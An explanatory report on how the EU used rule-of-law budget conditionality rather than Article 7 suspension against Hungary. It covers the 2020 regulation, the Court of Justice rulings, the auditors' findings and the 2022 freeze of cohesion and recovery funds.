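# EU rule-of-law budget conditionality and the funds frozen for Hungary

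## Why did the EU withhold money from Hungary instead of suspending its membership rights?

Under rule-of-law budget conditionality, the European Union withholds money from a member state whose government weakens the courts or tolerates corruption. Hungary is the main case. In December 2022, the EU blocked most of the development and recovery money it had set aside for the country. But Hungary, led by Viktor Orbán since 2010, kept its seat and vote in every EU body. The European Commission released €10.2 billion in December 2023, and the European Parliament challenged that decision in court. The EU released more money in 2026, after Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán's party, Fidesz, in an election and Magyar took office in May.

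Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union sets out a procedure that can end with a member state losing its vote if it breaks with the Union's common values. This is formal suspension, in which a state loses rights in an organisation but remains a member. With Hungary, the EU instead used benefit withholding, holding back money that comes with membership while leaving the country's seat and vote alone. Any agreement between states, including a future one on artificial intelligence, faces a choice between these two remedies when it has to deal with a member that breaks its terms.

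The European Parliament called for the first step under Article 7 against Hungary in September 2018, but more than eight years later the member states have not voted on that request. The voting rules account for much of the delay, but not all of it.

### The institutions and the money

The Commission, in Brussels, is the EU's executive. It has one commissioner from each member state, and it proposes laws, runs the budget and takes governments to court when they break EU rules. The Council consists of ministers from the national governments. It adopts laws, in most fields jointly with the Parliament, and usually decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Council is a separate body of presidents and prime ministers, which sets the Union's general direction and mostly decides by consensus. Citizens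 elect the Parliament directly, and its members (MEPs) sit in political groups, of which the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) is the largest. The Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, makes the final rulings on what EU law means.

EU money reaches Hungary through several channels. The largest at stake were the cohesion funds, which pay for the development of poorer regions through multi-year national programmes. Hungary's share for 2021 to 2027 was about €22 billion. The freeze hardly affected farm subsidies, which are run separately. After the pandemic, the EU also borrowed jointly to create the recovery facility, a fund of grants and loans that pays out when a state meets agreed reform and investment targets. Daily News Hungary puts its value to Hungary at around €10 billion. The Commission runs some programmes itself, such as Erasmus+ for student exchanges and Horizon Europe for research,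 and universities apply to those directly.

The EU funds a programme in two legal steps. It first makes a commitment, which is a legal promise of budget money, and later makes a payment, which transfers the money. For cohesion funds, the Commission advances a small part at the start, called pre-financing, but national authorities normally carry out a project and pay the contractors before claiming reimbursement from the Commission. The EU can block money at either step, with different effects. If the Commission blocks payments, a government can keep building at its own expense and collect the money later if it fixes the problems. But if the block lasts too long, the commitment lapses and the state loses the money permanently. The European Parliament, in *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary* (2025), put Hungary's permanent loss of cohesion money by then at more than €1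 billion.

According to the same resolution, the rule under which the Commission refused most cohesion reimbursements does not stop advance payments (pre-financing). Hungary therefore qualified for an extra €163.3 million in advances in 2025 and a further one-off €154 million for 2026, while most reimbursements were still blocked.

### What changed in Hungary after 2010

In April 2010 Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won about 53% of the vote and two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution. They adopted a new one the following year. They enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, dropped the rule that had given opposition parties a say in nominations, and barred the court from reviewing most budget and tax laws while public debt exceeded half of national income. They also cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced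 out a large group of senior judges at once. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against that measure in November 2012, but by then new judges held many of the posts.

A new media authority began work with a governing council made up entirely of Fidesz nominees. In 2018 the owners of more than 400 pro-government outlets donated them to a single foundation, and the government exempted the deal from competition review. The government also transferred most universities, mainly in 2021, to public interest trusts, which are foundations whose boards often included Fidesz politicians. The European Parliament noted that the Commission saw a serious risk to academic freedom because politicians could influence appointments, teaching and research. Another complaint was the lack of competition for public contracts. Around 2020 roughly four in ten drew only one bidder, and businesspeople close to the government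 profited from EU-financed work.

By 2025 the Parliament's list had grown much longer. It included emergency powers that had let the government override ordinary laws by decree since 2020, eight-day public consultations that produced no meaningful feedback, and the abolition of the Equal Treatment Authority in 2021. MEPs also pointed to a growing expert consensus that Hungary was no longer a democracy. In the ratings they cited, V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, classed the country as an electoral autocracy and Freedom House classed it as an "autocratising hybrid", but the Economist Intelligence Unit still classed it as a flawed democracy.

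Orbán's government defended its record by pointing out that the constitution it replaced dated formally from 1949 and the communist dictatorship, and that voters had renewed its majority in 2014, 2018 and 2022. Ministers argued that each contested institution had a counterpart elsewhere in the EU, and that the trusts freed universities from state administration. In a 2014 speech, Orbán openly described the state he was building as "illiberal", meaning that it put the national community ahead of liberal doctrine.

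Fidesz denied that the EU's procedures concerned law at all. According to bne IntelliNews' *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure*, Fidesz MEP Kinga Gál spoke of a 15-year witch hunt, fed by activist organisations, against a country that defended its interests and rejected illegal migration, "gender ideology" and fast-tracked EU membership for Ukraine. Fellow Fidesz member Csaba Dömötör said the Parliament produced a report to discredit Hungary before every general election.

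This argument has some basis, because the Parliament is a political body and its majorities disliked Orbán's policies on migration and sexuality as well as his treatment of judges. But the ruling on the judges' retirement age and later rulings on asylum came from a court, and they contradict the claim that the whole dispute had nothing to do with the rule of law. The argument from elections also has a weakness. In September 2025 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, found that successive electoral reforms had widened the gap between votes and seats and had turned Fidesz's wins since 2014 into two-thirds majorities.

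Since the change of government, Fidesz has accused the EU of double standards. In a July 2026 statement carried by Gondola's *Fidesz-KDNP* (2026), its MEPs complained that the Commission had kept silent while Magyar's majority removed the sitting president through a constitutional amendment and "beheaded" the Constitutional Court with retroactive rules. Their description of the new government's measures is partisan, but it is still a fair test of the EU's consistency, and it bears on how much the next government under scrutiny will trust the process.

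### How Article 7 works

The Treaty of Amsterdam introduced Article 7 in 1997, when the EU was preparing to admit former communist states. The article originally provided only for suspending a member state's rights. In 2000, the far-right Freedom Party entered Austria's government, and the other fourteen member states cut back their bilateral contacts with Vienna without any EU procedure to follow. The Treaty of Nice added a milder first step to Article 7 a year later.

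Article 7(1) provides for what amounts to a formal warning, which carries no penalty. One third of the member states, the Parliament or the Commission may propose it. The Council must hear the government concerned and may send it recommendations. It can then declare "a clear risk of a serious breach" of the Union's values if the Parliament consents and four fifths of the Council's members vote in favour. The state under scrutiny has no vote and does not count towards the total, so the warning needs the support of 21 of the other 26 governments, and six can block it.

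Under Article 7(2), the European Council may go further and find that a "serious and persistent breach" exists. Only the Commission or a third of the member states can propose this finding, and the Parliament must consent. The finding requires unanimity among the other member states, though abstentions do not block it. The Treaty does not require the warning to come first, so the leaders could in theory start with this step.

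Once the European Council has found a breach, Article 7(3) allows the Council to suspend "certain of the rights" of membership, including the right to vote in the Council. Suspension requires a stricter qualified majority than usual, 72% of the other member states (19 of 26) representing at least 65% of their population. The suspended state remains bound by all its obligations. The Council can later ease or lift the measures by the same majority. It cannot expel a member state because the treaties contain no procedure for doing so.

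The finding of breach requires unanimity, but press accounts often mistakenly attach that requirement to the later vote on sanctions. Genovese (2026), in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*, and Eunews (2025) both do this. A friendly government can veto the finding, but once it lets the finding through, it cannot by itself stop its ally from losing its vote.

When a government breaks EU rules, the Commission can ordinarily bring the state before the Court of Justice, which can impose fines. But such a case must rest on a specific obligation in EU law, and it proceeds one measure at a time. Article 7 also covers matters that the treaties leave to national governments, such as the make-up of a constitutional court. The European Parliament justifies this wider scope on the grounds that damage in one country also affects the others. Other member states rely on Hungarian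 courts and authorities under EU law, and a Hungarian minister helps make laws for all of them.

### Eight years without a vote

The Parliament adopted its proposal on 12 September 2018, based on a report by Judith Sargentini, a Dutch Green MEP, who described the developments in Hungary as a systemic threat to the Union's values. The vote was 448 to 197, with 48 abstentions. The Treaty requires two thirds of the votes cast, and Hungary argued before the Court of Justice that abstentions should count as votes cast. The motion would then have failed, with just under 65%. The Court rejected the challenge in June 2021.

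The Council held its first hearing on Hungary in September 2019, a year after the proposal. It had held six by April 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Resolution on ongoing hearings under Article 7(1) TEU regarding Hungary* (2024). The eighth took place on 27 May 2025, according to European Movement Ireland's *Just the Facts* (2025), and a ninth followed before November. At a hearing, the Commission and other governments raise their concerns and the Hungarian minister replies. During this period the Council never tried to establish whether a clear risk existed. It also sent Hungary no recommendations, although it could have done so at any point after hearing the government. Hungary held the Council's rotating presidency for half of 2024, and no hearing took place during those months.

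The usual explanation is that Hungary had an ally that would veto a finding of breach. In December 2017 the Commission started Article 7 proceedings against Poland, where the governing Law and Justice party was remaking the courts. Orbán had already announced that Hungary would never support sanctions on Poland, and Poland made the same promise to Hungary when it faced proceedings of its own. Since the Treaty excludes only the state under scrutiny from the vote, each government could veto a finding against the other. Kim Lane Scheppele, a constitutional scholar at Princeton, proposed proceeding against both at once so that neither could vote in the other's case. It is doubtful that the Treaty permits this, and the European Council never tested it. Hungary still had an ally after Poland changed government in 2023 and the Commission ended its case against Poland the next year. Robert Fico,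 who had returned to power in Slovakia in autumn 2023, said in January 2024 that he would not agree to punish Hungary.

This explains why nobody expected Hungary to lose its vote, but not why the Council never issued the warning, which required a four-fifths majority. Two governments cannot block that majority, since doing so takes six. Papp (2026), in *Az Európai Bizottság üdvözli a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatal megszüntetését*, a report from Brussels for the Hungarian daily Népszava, attributes the failure to the other member states' lack of will. That seems right but incomplete. The governments' reasons are harder to document because they never had to vote and so never had to explain themselves. A failed vote would have handed Orbán a victory, a successful one would have led only to a finding that Hungary's allies could veto, and some governments may have wanted to avoid a precedent that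 others could use against them. Party ties probably also mattered in the early years, because Fidesz belonged to the EPP group, along with the parties of several heads of government, until March 2021.

The MEPs who handled the file were scathing. Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield, a French Green who took it over from Sargentini, called the result a "fiasco" when she left in June 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Rule of law in Hungary*. Her successor, the Dutch Green Tineke Strik, blamed the Commission and the Council for letting the erosion continue, and Sophie Wilmès, a liberal MEP and former Belgian prime minister, said the hearings had clearly changed nothing in Hungary. In May 2025, after the eighth hearing, Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice, told reporters that the concerns had grown worse and that the procedure should stay open until Hungary resolved them, according to Yeni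 Şafak's *EU to maintain Article 7 procedure over Hungary's 'rule of law breaches'* (2025). The ministers kept it open. In November 2025 the European Parliament voted by 415 to 193, with 28 abstentions, to press the case again, but the Council again did not vote.

### Where the procedure stands in December 2026

Magyar wanted the procedure closed quickly. *Végleg lezárulhat a csörte az Európai Parlament és Magyarország között* (Zádori, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he and the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, agreed that this could happen by the autumn. Daily News Hungary reported that Magyar named October or November and argued that his government's new anti-corruption measures were sufficient grounds. The Council also heard the new government in June, and McGrath welcomed its commitment to reform.

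Metsola cannot close the case alone, however. The Parliament made the proposal, and withdrawing it will take a two-thirds majority of MEPs, which Genovese puts at 480 of the 719 sitting members. If the Parliament counts only votes cast, as it did in 2018, absences and abstentions would lower that figure. The EPP, which now includes Tisza, has 184 seats and wants to give Magyar a political success. The three groups to its right have almost 200 seats and have always regarded Article 7 as an intrusion into national politics. At full attendance, these four groups would still be about a hundred votes short, so the Socialists and the liberal Renew group would decide the outcome.

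Strik, who still leads on the file, said in September that she would work through a checklist. The checklist includes repealing a law that restricts minors' access to books and films showing homosexuality or gender transition. Magyar's government had neither repealed that law nor promised to. A delegation of MEPs visited Hungary in late October. It found many positive changes but still had some concerns and expected further progress, Karóczkai (2026) reported for the news site Index in *Az EP-delegáció szerint sok pozitív változás történt Magyarországon, de maradtak még aggályaik*.

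The budget measures and the Article 7 procedure are easy to confuse at this point, because the first ended while the second continued. On 13 October, Teraz.sk's *EÚ ukončila konanie voči Maďarsku, uvoľnila 4,2 miliardy eur* (2026) reported that the EU had ended its proceedings against Hungary, meaning the budget measures, with €4.2 billion released and Hungarian universities fully back in Erasmus+ and Horizon. On 24 November, Tisza and Fidesz MEPs clashed over Article 7 in a plenary debate, according to *Az Európai Parlamentben szólalkoztak össze a tiszás és a fideszes képviselők* (Karóczkai and Dózsa, 2026). In *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*, the EPP Group argues that the country no longer breaches the Union's values and that the case concerns past violations.

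The Socialists disagree and, as of 7 December, were demanding further democratic reforms first. The question had also become part of the bargaining over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle of posts, according to Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026). So Magyar's autumn target has slipped. In September, Strik estimated that her report would be ready in early 2027. Sandro Gozi, a Renew MEP, had warned that closing the case without real changes would make it look like a purely political decision. A trade over parliamentary posts would give much the same impression, whichever way the vote goes.

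### The routes through the budget

The EU could withhold money without the agreement of every other government. Any one of Hungary's allies could veto a finding of breach in the European Council, but none could alone block a decision that the Council takes by qualified majority, and the Commission makes some funding decisions by itself. The grounds for withholding money were narrower, however. The governments could have judged Hungarian democracy as a whole under Article 7, whereas to withhold funds the EU had to point to a risk to its budget or to a condition attached to the particular fund.

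The EU withheld the money under three laws. The conditionality regulation of 2020 protects the EU budget in general. The rules for cohesion funds set "enabling conditions" that a state must meet before the EU reimburses its spending, and the one at issue was respect for the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The recovery facility came with 27 "super milestones", reforms that Hungary had to complete before it could receive any regular payment. The amounts below are from the end of 2022. They cannot be added together because the €6.3 billion is part of the €22 billion. The recovery money later grew to about €10 billion, mainly through loans.

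| Legal route | How it blocks money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionality regulation | The Council suspends commitments, by qualified majority, when rule-of-law breaches threaten the sound management of EU money | €6.3 billion |
| Enabling condition for cohesion funds | The Commission refuses to reimburse spending until the state meets the Charter requirement | About €22 billion |
| Recovery facility | The Commission makes no regular payment until Hungary completes the super milestones | €5.8 billion in grants |

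## How does the 2020 conditionality regulation work?

The conditionality regulation is the only one of the three laws made specifically to protect EU money from breaches of the rule of law. It covers the whole EU budget, including the farm subsidies that the other two leave out. But it does not give the EU a general power to punish a government for undemocratic behaviour, and most disputes about it concern that limit.

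### What the Commission has to prove

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2092* (2020) allows the EU to withhold money from a member state only if the Commission establishes that the state has breached a principle of the rule of law and that the breach affects the EU budget, or seriously risks affecting it, "in a sufficiently direct way".

The regulation's rule-of-law principles include open and lawful law-making, legal certainty, a ban on arbitrary executive decisions, access to independent courts, the separation of powers and equality before the law. The regulation also lists warning signs, such as threats to the independence of judges, conflicts of interest among officials and failure to carry out court judgments.

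The breach must also concern the handling of EU money. The regulation names seven areas, including the award of public contracts, the prosecution of fraud and the recovery of money wrongly paid. An eighth covers any other conduct by the authorities that is relevant to the budget. One of the seven is cooperation with OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, and with the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes crimes against the EU budget. States must cooperate with the prosecutor's office only if they have joined it, so Orbán's government did not breach this duty by staying out.

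Suppose a minister can dismiss prosecutors at will. This may well breach the separation of powers, but the Commission can use the regulation only if those prosecutors handle fraud against the EU budget and are likely to drop such cases under pressure. The EU can act before money goes missing if the risk is serious. In *Judgment of the Court (Full Court)* (2022), the European Court of Justice rejected Hungary's challenge to the regulation. It held that a serious risk means a high probability of harm, and that the Commission must show a "genuine link" between the breach and that risk.

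This link makes the regulation much narrower than Article 7, which covers all the Union's values. The regulation protects only the rule of law, and only where EU money is at stake. For example, the concentration of Hungarian media in one pro-government foundation was an obvious concern under Article 7, but the Commission would have struggled to show that it directly affected the EU budget.

Because of this link, the EU must also lift the measures once the budget is no longer at risk, even if the breach continues. In principle, a government could fix its handling of contracts and prosecutions that involve EU money and change nothing else. The regulation is broader than Article 7 in one respect, because it lets the EU withhold money over a single breach if the effect on the budget is direct enough, while suspending a state's voting rights under Article 7 requires a "serious and persistent"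 breach.

### From notification to vote

The Commission may first ask a government for information. If it finds reasonable grounds to act and considers that no other EU procedure would protect the budget better, it sends the government a written notification. The following deadlines then apply.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The government replies and may offer remedial measures, meaning reforms to fix the problems | One to three months, as the Commission decides |
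| The Commission assesses the reply and tells the government which measures it intends to propose | About one month |
| The government comments, in particular on whether the measures are proportionate | One month |
| The Commission sends its proposal to the Council | One month |
| The Council adopts, amends or rejects the proposal | One month, or up to three in exceptional circumstances |

The whole procedure takes five to nine months, according to *The rule of law in the EU* (2024), a report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor. The Commission has no deadline for sending the notification, and its one-month limit for assessing the member state's reply is only indicative. But once a proposal reaches the Council, ministers have at most three months to decide, whereas Article 7 sets no such deadline. The Commission can call for a meeting if the presidency does not schedule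 one.

The government under scrutiny keeps its vote, which it would not under Article 7. But the Council decides by qualified majority, and blocking a decision takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. Hungary and Poland together have about a tenth of that population. The Council can also amend the Commission's proposal by the same majority, so ministers can weaken a measure without rejecting it. The Parliament has no vote, but the Commission must keep it informed, and MEPs may invite the Commission to discuss its findings.

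Under the regulation's preamble, a government that believes the Commission has treated it unfairly may ask the president of the European Council to put the matter to the next meeting of EU leaders. The Council should then wait until the leaders have discussed it, which should normally take no more than three months. Although the European Council works by consensus, this step does not give the leaders a veto. The European Court of Justice pointed out that a preamble has no binding force and that the regulation's articles give the European Council no role.

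### What the EU can withhold

The measures the Council can take depend on who manages the money. For programmes that national authorities run, such as the cohesion funds, it can suspend or reduce commitments, suspend payments, cut pre-financing or delay programme approval. For programmes that the Commission runs, the Council can act only where the recipient is a government entity. It can ban new grants and contracts with that entity, suspend or end existing ones, and demand early repayment of loans. Government entities include some private-law bodies that perform a public service with state guarantees, which later mattered for Hungary's public interest trusts.

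The measures must be proportionate to the actual or potential effect of the breach on the EU budget. The Council therefore has to start from an estimate of how much EU money is at risk, rather than choose a sum large enough to make a government give in. It must also consider how serious and widespread the breach is and how long it has lasted. As far as possible, the measures should target the programmes that the breach affects. The European Court of Justice has ruled that the EU may target other programmes only if it cannot otherwise protect the budget. The Commission has to justify doing so, and the amount must still match the harm to the budget.

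A government that loses EU money must normally keep paying the people and organisations the programme was meant for. If a building firm has completed an EU-funded road, for instance, the national authority still owes it the agreed sum, even though the Commission will not reimburse the authority. The government must report every three months on whether it is meeting these obligations. Recipients who are not paid can complain to the Commission through a website, but they must first complain formally to their own authorities. The Commission can then recover money from the government or cut the programme's funding.

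Hungary told the Court that this rule would force it to finance programmes it had not freely designed, and that the extra spending could push its deficit over EU limits. The judges replied that the rule created no new obligation, because national authorities already had to pay recipients. They added that a government that plans its budget around EU money takes the risk of failing to meet the conditions for it.

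That answers the legal objection, but not the practical one. The European Court of Auditors warned that a government may lack the money or the legal means to run a programme properly without EU support. Students might then lose their Erasmus+ places, although they had no part in the breach. The auditors held the member state responsible for such harm, not the Commission. But a rule that makes the government responsible does not ensure that citizens receive the money or blame the government if they don't.

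### How the measures end

A government can adopt new reforms at any time and notify the Commission, with evidence, that it now meets the conditions. The Commission should respond within a month, but it can take longer if it gives reasons. Even without a request, it must reassess the case within a year of the Council adopting the measures. If it finds that the government has fixed the problems, it proposes that the Council lift the measures. If the government has fixed only some of the problems, the Commission proposes adjusting the measures. Otherwise it sends the government a decision explaining why they remain in place.

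The Council lifts measures by the same qualified majority that it needs to impose them, and it can vote to do so only after the Commission makes a proposal. The measures have no expiry date, so they stay in force if the Council cannot reach that majority. Once measures are adopted, delay therefore hurts the government concerned, which also loses money as suspended commitments lapse.

### The 2018 proposal and the 2020 veto

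The Commission proposed a much stronger law in May 2018. It would have covered "generalised deficiencies" in the rule of law, and the Commission's measures would have taken effect automatically unless a qualified majority in the Council rejected them within a month. Under the law as adopted, the Council must approve measures by qualified majority, so a government can keep its money if it has enough allies to form a blocking minority.

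The Parliament backed the proposal in April 2019, but many governments had doubts. The Council's lawyers had questioned the plan in a 2018 opinion, which later leaked. According to Hungary's account in court, they held that a funding condition must be sufficiently connected to the purpose of the funding. In the negotiations, the governments removed the reversed vote and added the requirement of a sufficiently direct link. The European Court of Auditors concluded that the link requirement made the regulation harder to apply than the Commission had intended.

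In July 2020, EU leaders agreed on the outline of a seven-year budget and a recovery fund, together worth about €1.8 trillion, and on some form of conditionality. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council settled the text of the regulation in November. Hungary and Poland could not stop the regulation, because it needed only a qualified majority. Instead, they blocked the budget and the borrowing for the recovery fund, which both required unanimity, while other countries were waiting for the money in the middle of the pandemic.

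On 10 and 11 December 2020, EU leaders reached a compromise that left the regulation's text unchanged but set out how the Commission would use it. The Commission would write guidelines and propose no measures until they were complete. If a member state challenged the regulation in court, the Commission would wait for the ruling before completing them. Hungary and Poland dropped their veto, and the regulation applied from 1 January 2021. Both governments challenged it in court in March 2021.

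Kim Lane Scheppele and two other law professors, Laurent Pech and Sébastien Platon, objected that the leaders had no power to tell the Commission when to apply a law in force. MEPs agreed, and in October 2021 the Parliament sued the Commission for failing to act. The Commission had reason to wait, because losing in court after freezing money would have been embarrassing and expensive. Lack of preparation does not excuse the delay, however, because the auditors found that a first draft of the guidelines was ready in March 2021, a year before the Commission published the final version. The Commission sent its first notification, to Hungary, on 27 April 2022, almost 16 months after the regulation began to apply and just over three weeks after Orbán won another election. The Parliament then withdrew its case.

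### Why Hungary and Poland lost in court

The Court of Justice ruled on both challenges on 16 February 2022. All its judges sat together, which is rare, and ten member states joined the proceedings to defend the regulation. The Court livestreamed its rulings for the first time, according to Barbara Grabowska-Moroz's *Introductory Note to Case C-156/21, Hung. v. Eur. Parl. & Council*. On a preliminary point, the judges refused the Council's request to disregard Hungary's references to the leaked legal opinion, partly because openness about how laws are drafted helps build citizens' trust.

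Hungary's first main argument was that the EU had no power to adopt the regulation. The Parliament and the Council had relied on a treaty article that lets them make "financial rules" for carrying out the budget. Hungary argued that a definition of the rule of law is not a financial rule. It added that almost any national law has at least an indirect effect on EU money, so the EU could use the same reasoning to supervise nearly everything a state does.

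Both sides accepted that the EU may attach conditions to its money. They disagreed about whether a condition could rest on a general value or had to relate closely to a particular programme. The judges accepted the general condition. They reasoned that member states pay into a common budget because they trust one another to spend it responsibly, and that the EU cannot be sure a state has spent money lawfully if no independent court can check. The judges also held that a country must respect the Union's values after it joins, as well as to gain entry. They answered the fear of unlimited supervision by pointing to the direct link, which lets the EU examine national courts and prosecutors under the regulation only so far as their work matters to its budget.

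Hungary's second argument was that the regulation bypassed Article 7. It said the treaties provide a single procedure for judging whether a state respects the Union's values, with high voting thresholds and a limited role for the Court. The regulation, it argued, let the EU reach much the same judgment by qualified majority, with full review by the Court.

The judges agreed that the EU may not use ordinary legislation to create a parallel procedure with the same aim, subject and measures as Article 7, but they found that the two procedures differ on each count. Article 7 is meant to penalise serious breaches and make a government end them, and it can affect any membership right, whereas the regulation is meant to protect the budget and all its measures concern money. The rule on lifting measures was important support for this distinction, because a penalty for a breach would not have to end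 while the breach continued. The judges also found that Article 7 is not the only way EU law protects the Union's values, and they listed others, including ordinary court cases over judicial independence.

Third, Hungary argued that the regulation was too vague for a government to know what it had to do. It described the rule of law as an ideal that no state fully achieves and that each country understands in light of its own constitution. It gave the example of prosecutors who take instructions from ministers. The Commission had not criticised this practice in some member states in its annual reports, while the Court had expressed serious concern about it in cases on arrest warrants. Hungary also objected that the word "risk" would allow penalties for unproven harm.

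The judges replied that a law may use abstract terms because legislators cannot foresee every case. The regulation's principles had long appeared in the Court's own rulings, and all the member states had accepted them. States have some freedom in how they organise their courts, but all must achieve the same result. On risk, the judges relied on the requirement of a high probability and on the Commission's duty to base its findings on evidence that the government can contest. They did not separately address Hungary's example of the prosecutors, although it was a reasonable one.

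Poland made similar arguments in its own case and added others. The European Court of Justice's *Republic of Poland v European Parliament, Council of the European Union* (2022) lists among them the treaty rules on the EU's revenue and long-term budget, and subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do so adequately themselves. The Court dismissed both cases in full. The Budapest Business Journal's *CJEU dismisses conditionality mechanism challenges by Hungary, Poland* reports that Judit Varga, Hungary's justice minister, called the ruling "politically motivated" and linked it to the country's new legislation on children's sexual education, but that legislation played no part in the Court's reasoning.

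### Criticism of the judgments

Grabowska-Moroz thinks these may be the Court's most important rulings on the rule of law because they put it at the forefront of the EU's identity. Others worry about the effect on national powers. *Protection of the Rule of Law and 'Competence Creep' via the Budget*, by the Italian legal scholar Marco Fisicaro, examines the problem of "competence creep", the EU's gradual expansion into fields that the treaties leave to its members. The worry has some basis. If the EU may attach a condition to all its spending because sound spending depends on it, legislators could defend other general conditions in the same way. The direct link requirement is the main safeguard, but neither the regulation nor the Court gave detailed criteria for it.

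The distinction between protecting the budget and penalising a government is also less clear than the judges suggested. Under the preamble, the EU should consider whether the government acted intentionally and how far it has cooperated. These factors make sense for setting a punishment, but they are of little use in working out how much money is at risk. A government that loses billions will also feel the same pressure whatever the legal purpose of the measure.

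Still, the distinction matters in practice because the EU has to calculate its measures from the risk to its money and release the funds once that risk has gone. The governments have an interest in keeping to this reading, since the Court upheld the regulation on that basis. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council conclusions on special report No 3/2024* (2024), a response to the auditors, accordingly describes the regulation as "primarily a budgetary instrument". The Court did not approve the regulation as a means of restoring democracy in Hungary.

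### What the auditors found in 2024

The auditors examined how the Commission had used the regulation and the two other laws in Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Poland and Romania. They judged the regulation an improvement on what existed before. They also found that the Commission had handled Hungary's case fairly and within the deadlines, which weakens the claim that it invented a case for political reasons.

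The auditors criticised how the Commission handled countries where it had not used the regulation. The Commission had screened all 27 member states and found potential problems in nine. It looked more closely at four, sent formal requests for information to two, Hungary and Poland, and notified only Hungary. The auditors found no documented criteria for moving a country from one stage to the next. In Poland's case, the Commission studied the government's answers, considered going further and decided to keep monitoring. It did not record why it left the regulation unused, even though it was blocking Polish money under the two other laws. It may have had good reasons, since the regulation applies only where other procedures would not protect the budget better. Without a record, however, the Commission cannot easily show that it held Hungary and Poland to the same standard.

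Part of the problem was a shortage of staff. By February 2023, the Commission had assigned ten people to the regulation, but they had other duties and amounted to only five full-time posts for 27 countries. The Commission's internal guidance also did not make clear which threats to judicial independence were linked directly enough to the budget, though staff could presume a direct link if similar conduct had harmed the budget before.

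The auditors also doubted whether the reforms would work or last. A government can pass the laws the Commission asks for and create a new anti-corruption body without reducing corruption, which would make the process a "box-ticking exercise". It can also reverse the reforms after it has received the money, or weaken the rule of law in another area while the Commission checks its earlier promises. The regulation required only one report on its effectiveness, the European Commission's *Application of Regulation 2020/2092 on a general regime of conditionality* (2024). The auditors recommended annual reports and asked the Commission to propose lifting measures only when it has solid, up-to-date evidence.

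The auditors also warned that the EU may find it easier to release money than to block it. Governments can discuss a vote on lifting measures alongside decisions that need unanimity, such as aid to Ukraine, and the state that has lost its money can then offer its consent in exchange. The auditors described this danger in general terms. They had not audited the release of €10.2 billion in December 2023, which came after they had finished their fieldwork. Schickler (2024), in *Court of auditors slams horse-trading with Orbán over rule of law*, went further than their report and wrote that they had condemned a deal of this kind with Hungary.

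## What was frozen in 2022, and how were the amounts set?

The EU froze three amounts of funding for Hungary in December 2022. The Council suspended €6.3 billion under the conditionality regulation on 15 December, less than eight months after the Commission's notification of 27 April. Only this amount was based on an estimate of how much EU money was at risk. The other two, about €22 billion in cohesion funds and €5.8 billion in recovery grants, were what Hungary could have received from each fund.

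### What the Commission found

Most of the evidence is in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2022), which went to ministers on 18 September. It mainly concerns public procurement, the process by which authorities buy works and services. Commission auditors had found serious irregularities in Hungarian tenders under the 2007–2013 and 2014–2020 EU budgets. In the second period, Hungary faced the highest financial corrections of any member state, with the Commission cutting or reclaiming EU money to make up for the irregularities.

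The most telling evidence was a statistical analysis of more than 270,000 Hungarian public contracts from 2005 to 2021, which the Corruption Research Center Budapest carried out for the Commission. Up to 2010, firms with political connections were 1.5 to 2.1 times as likely to win a contract as other firms. From 2011 the ratio was 2.5 to 3 for all public contracts, and 3.3 to 4.4 for those with EU funding. These figures cannot prove that officials rigged any particular tender, and Hungary disputed the data and the method. But the advantage was largest for EU-funded contracts, which helped the Commission show the direct link to the EU budget that the regulation requires.

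Hungary replied that tenders with only one bidder were less common for EU-funded contracts than for nationally funded ones, so its controls on EU money must be working. The Commission answered that a lower rate did not prove this. Hungary also argued that irregularities from before 2021, when the regulation began to apply, could not count. The Commission counted them because the same problems had continued afterwards. Hungary also complained of unequal treatment. The Commission conceded that other member states did worse on some indicators but said that it had assessed the situation as a whole. Hungary's complaint had some merit, since the European Court of Auditors later found no documented criteria for choosing which countries to pursue.

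The Commission's concerns about conflicts of interest centred on the public interest trusts. These trusts received large sums of public money, and members of parliament and state secretaries could sit on their boards, but Hungarian law expressly exempted board members from the usual conflict-of-interest rules. The government acknowledged the exemption but called the danger hypothetical.

The Commission was concerned that one official, the prosecutor general, controlled a strictly hierarchical prosecution service. Superiors could reassign a case without giving reasons, and nobody could effectively challenge in court a decision to drop a corruption case. Hungary replied that a hierarchy does not in itself breach the rule of law and that the prosecutor general then in office had never taken a case away from a prosecutor. These weaknesses mattered more because Hungary had stayed out of the European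 Public Prosecutor's Office, so only its own service could prosecute fraud against the EU budget in the country.

The authorities also regularly withdrew projects from EU funding once OLAF began to investigate them, then paid for them with national money. This protected the EU budget in the individual case, but the contractor could still collect the full price and nobody had to answer for the irregularity. In July 2022, three months after the notification, Hungary also stopped requiring members of parliament to declare their assets and asked only for their income and business interests.

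### The 17 remedial measures

Hungary contested the findings but offered reforms. It made its first offer in a letter of 19 July, after the deadline for its reply. The Commission still sent a letter the next day setting out the measures it intended to propose. Hungary submitted 17 remedial measures on 22 August and made further commitments on 13 September.

Two of the measures created new bodies. An Integrity Authority would oversee the spending of EU money, and could halt a tender for up to two months and recommend that firms lose access to EU funding. An Anti-Corruption Task Force would draw half its members from outside government. Another measure dealt with anti-fraud strategies and asset declarations, one with the trusts, and one with court review of decisions to drop corruption cases.

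Eight of Hungary's remedial measures concerned procurement. They included a promise to bring the share of single-bidder tenders below 15%, a free public database of contracts, and training and financial help for small firms that wanted to bid. The last four covered audits, publication of public spending, cooperation with OLAF, and the use of Arachne, a Commission tool that searches data on contractors for signs of fraud.

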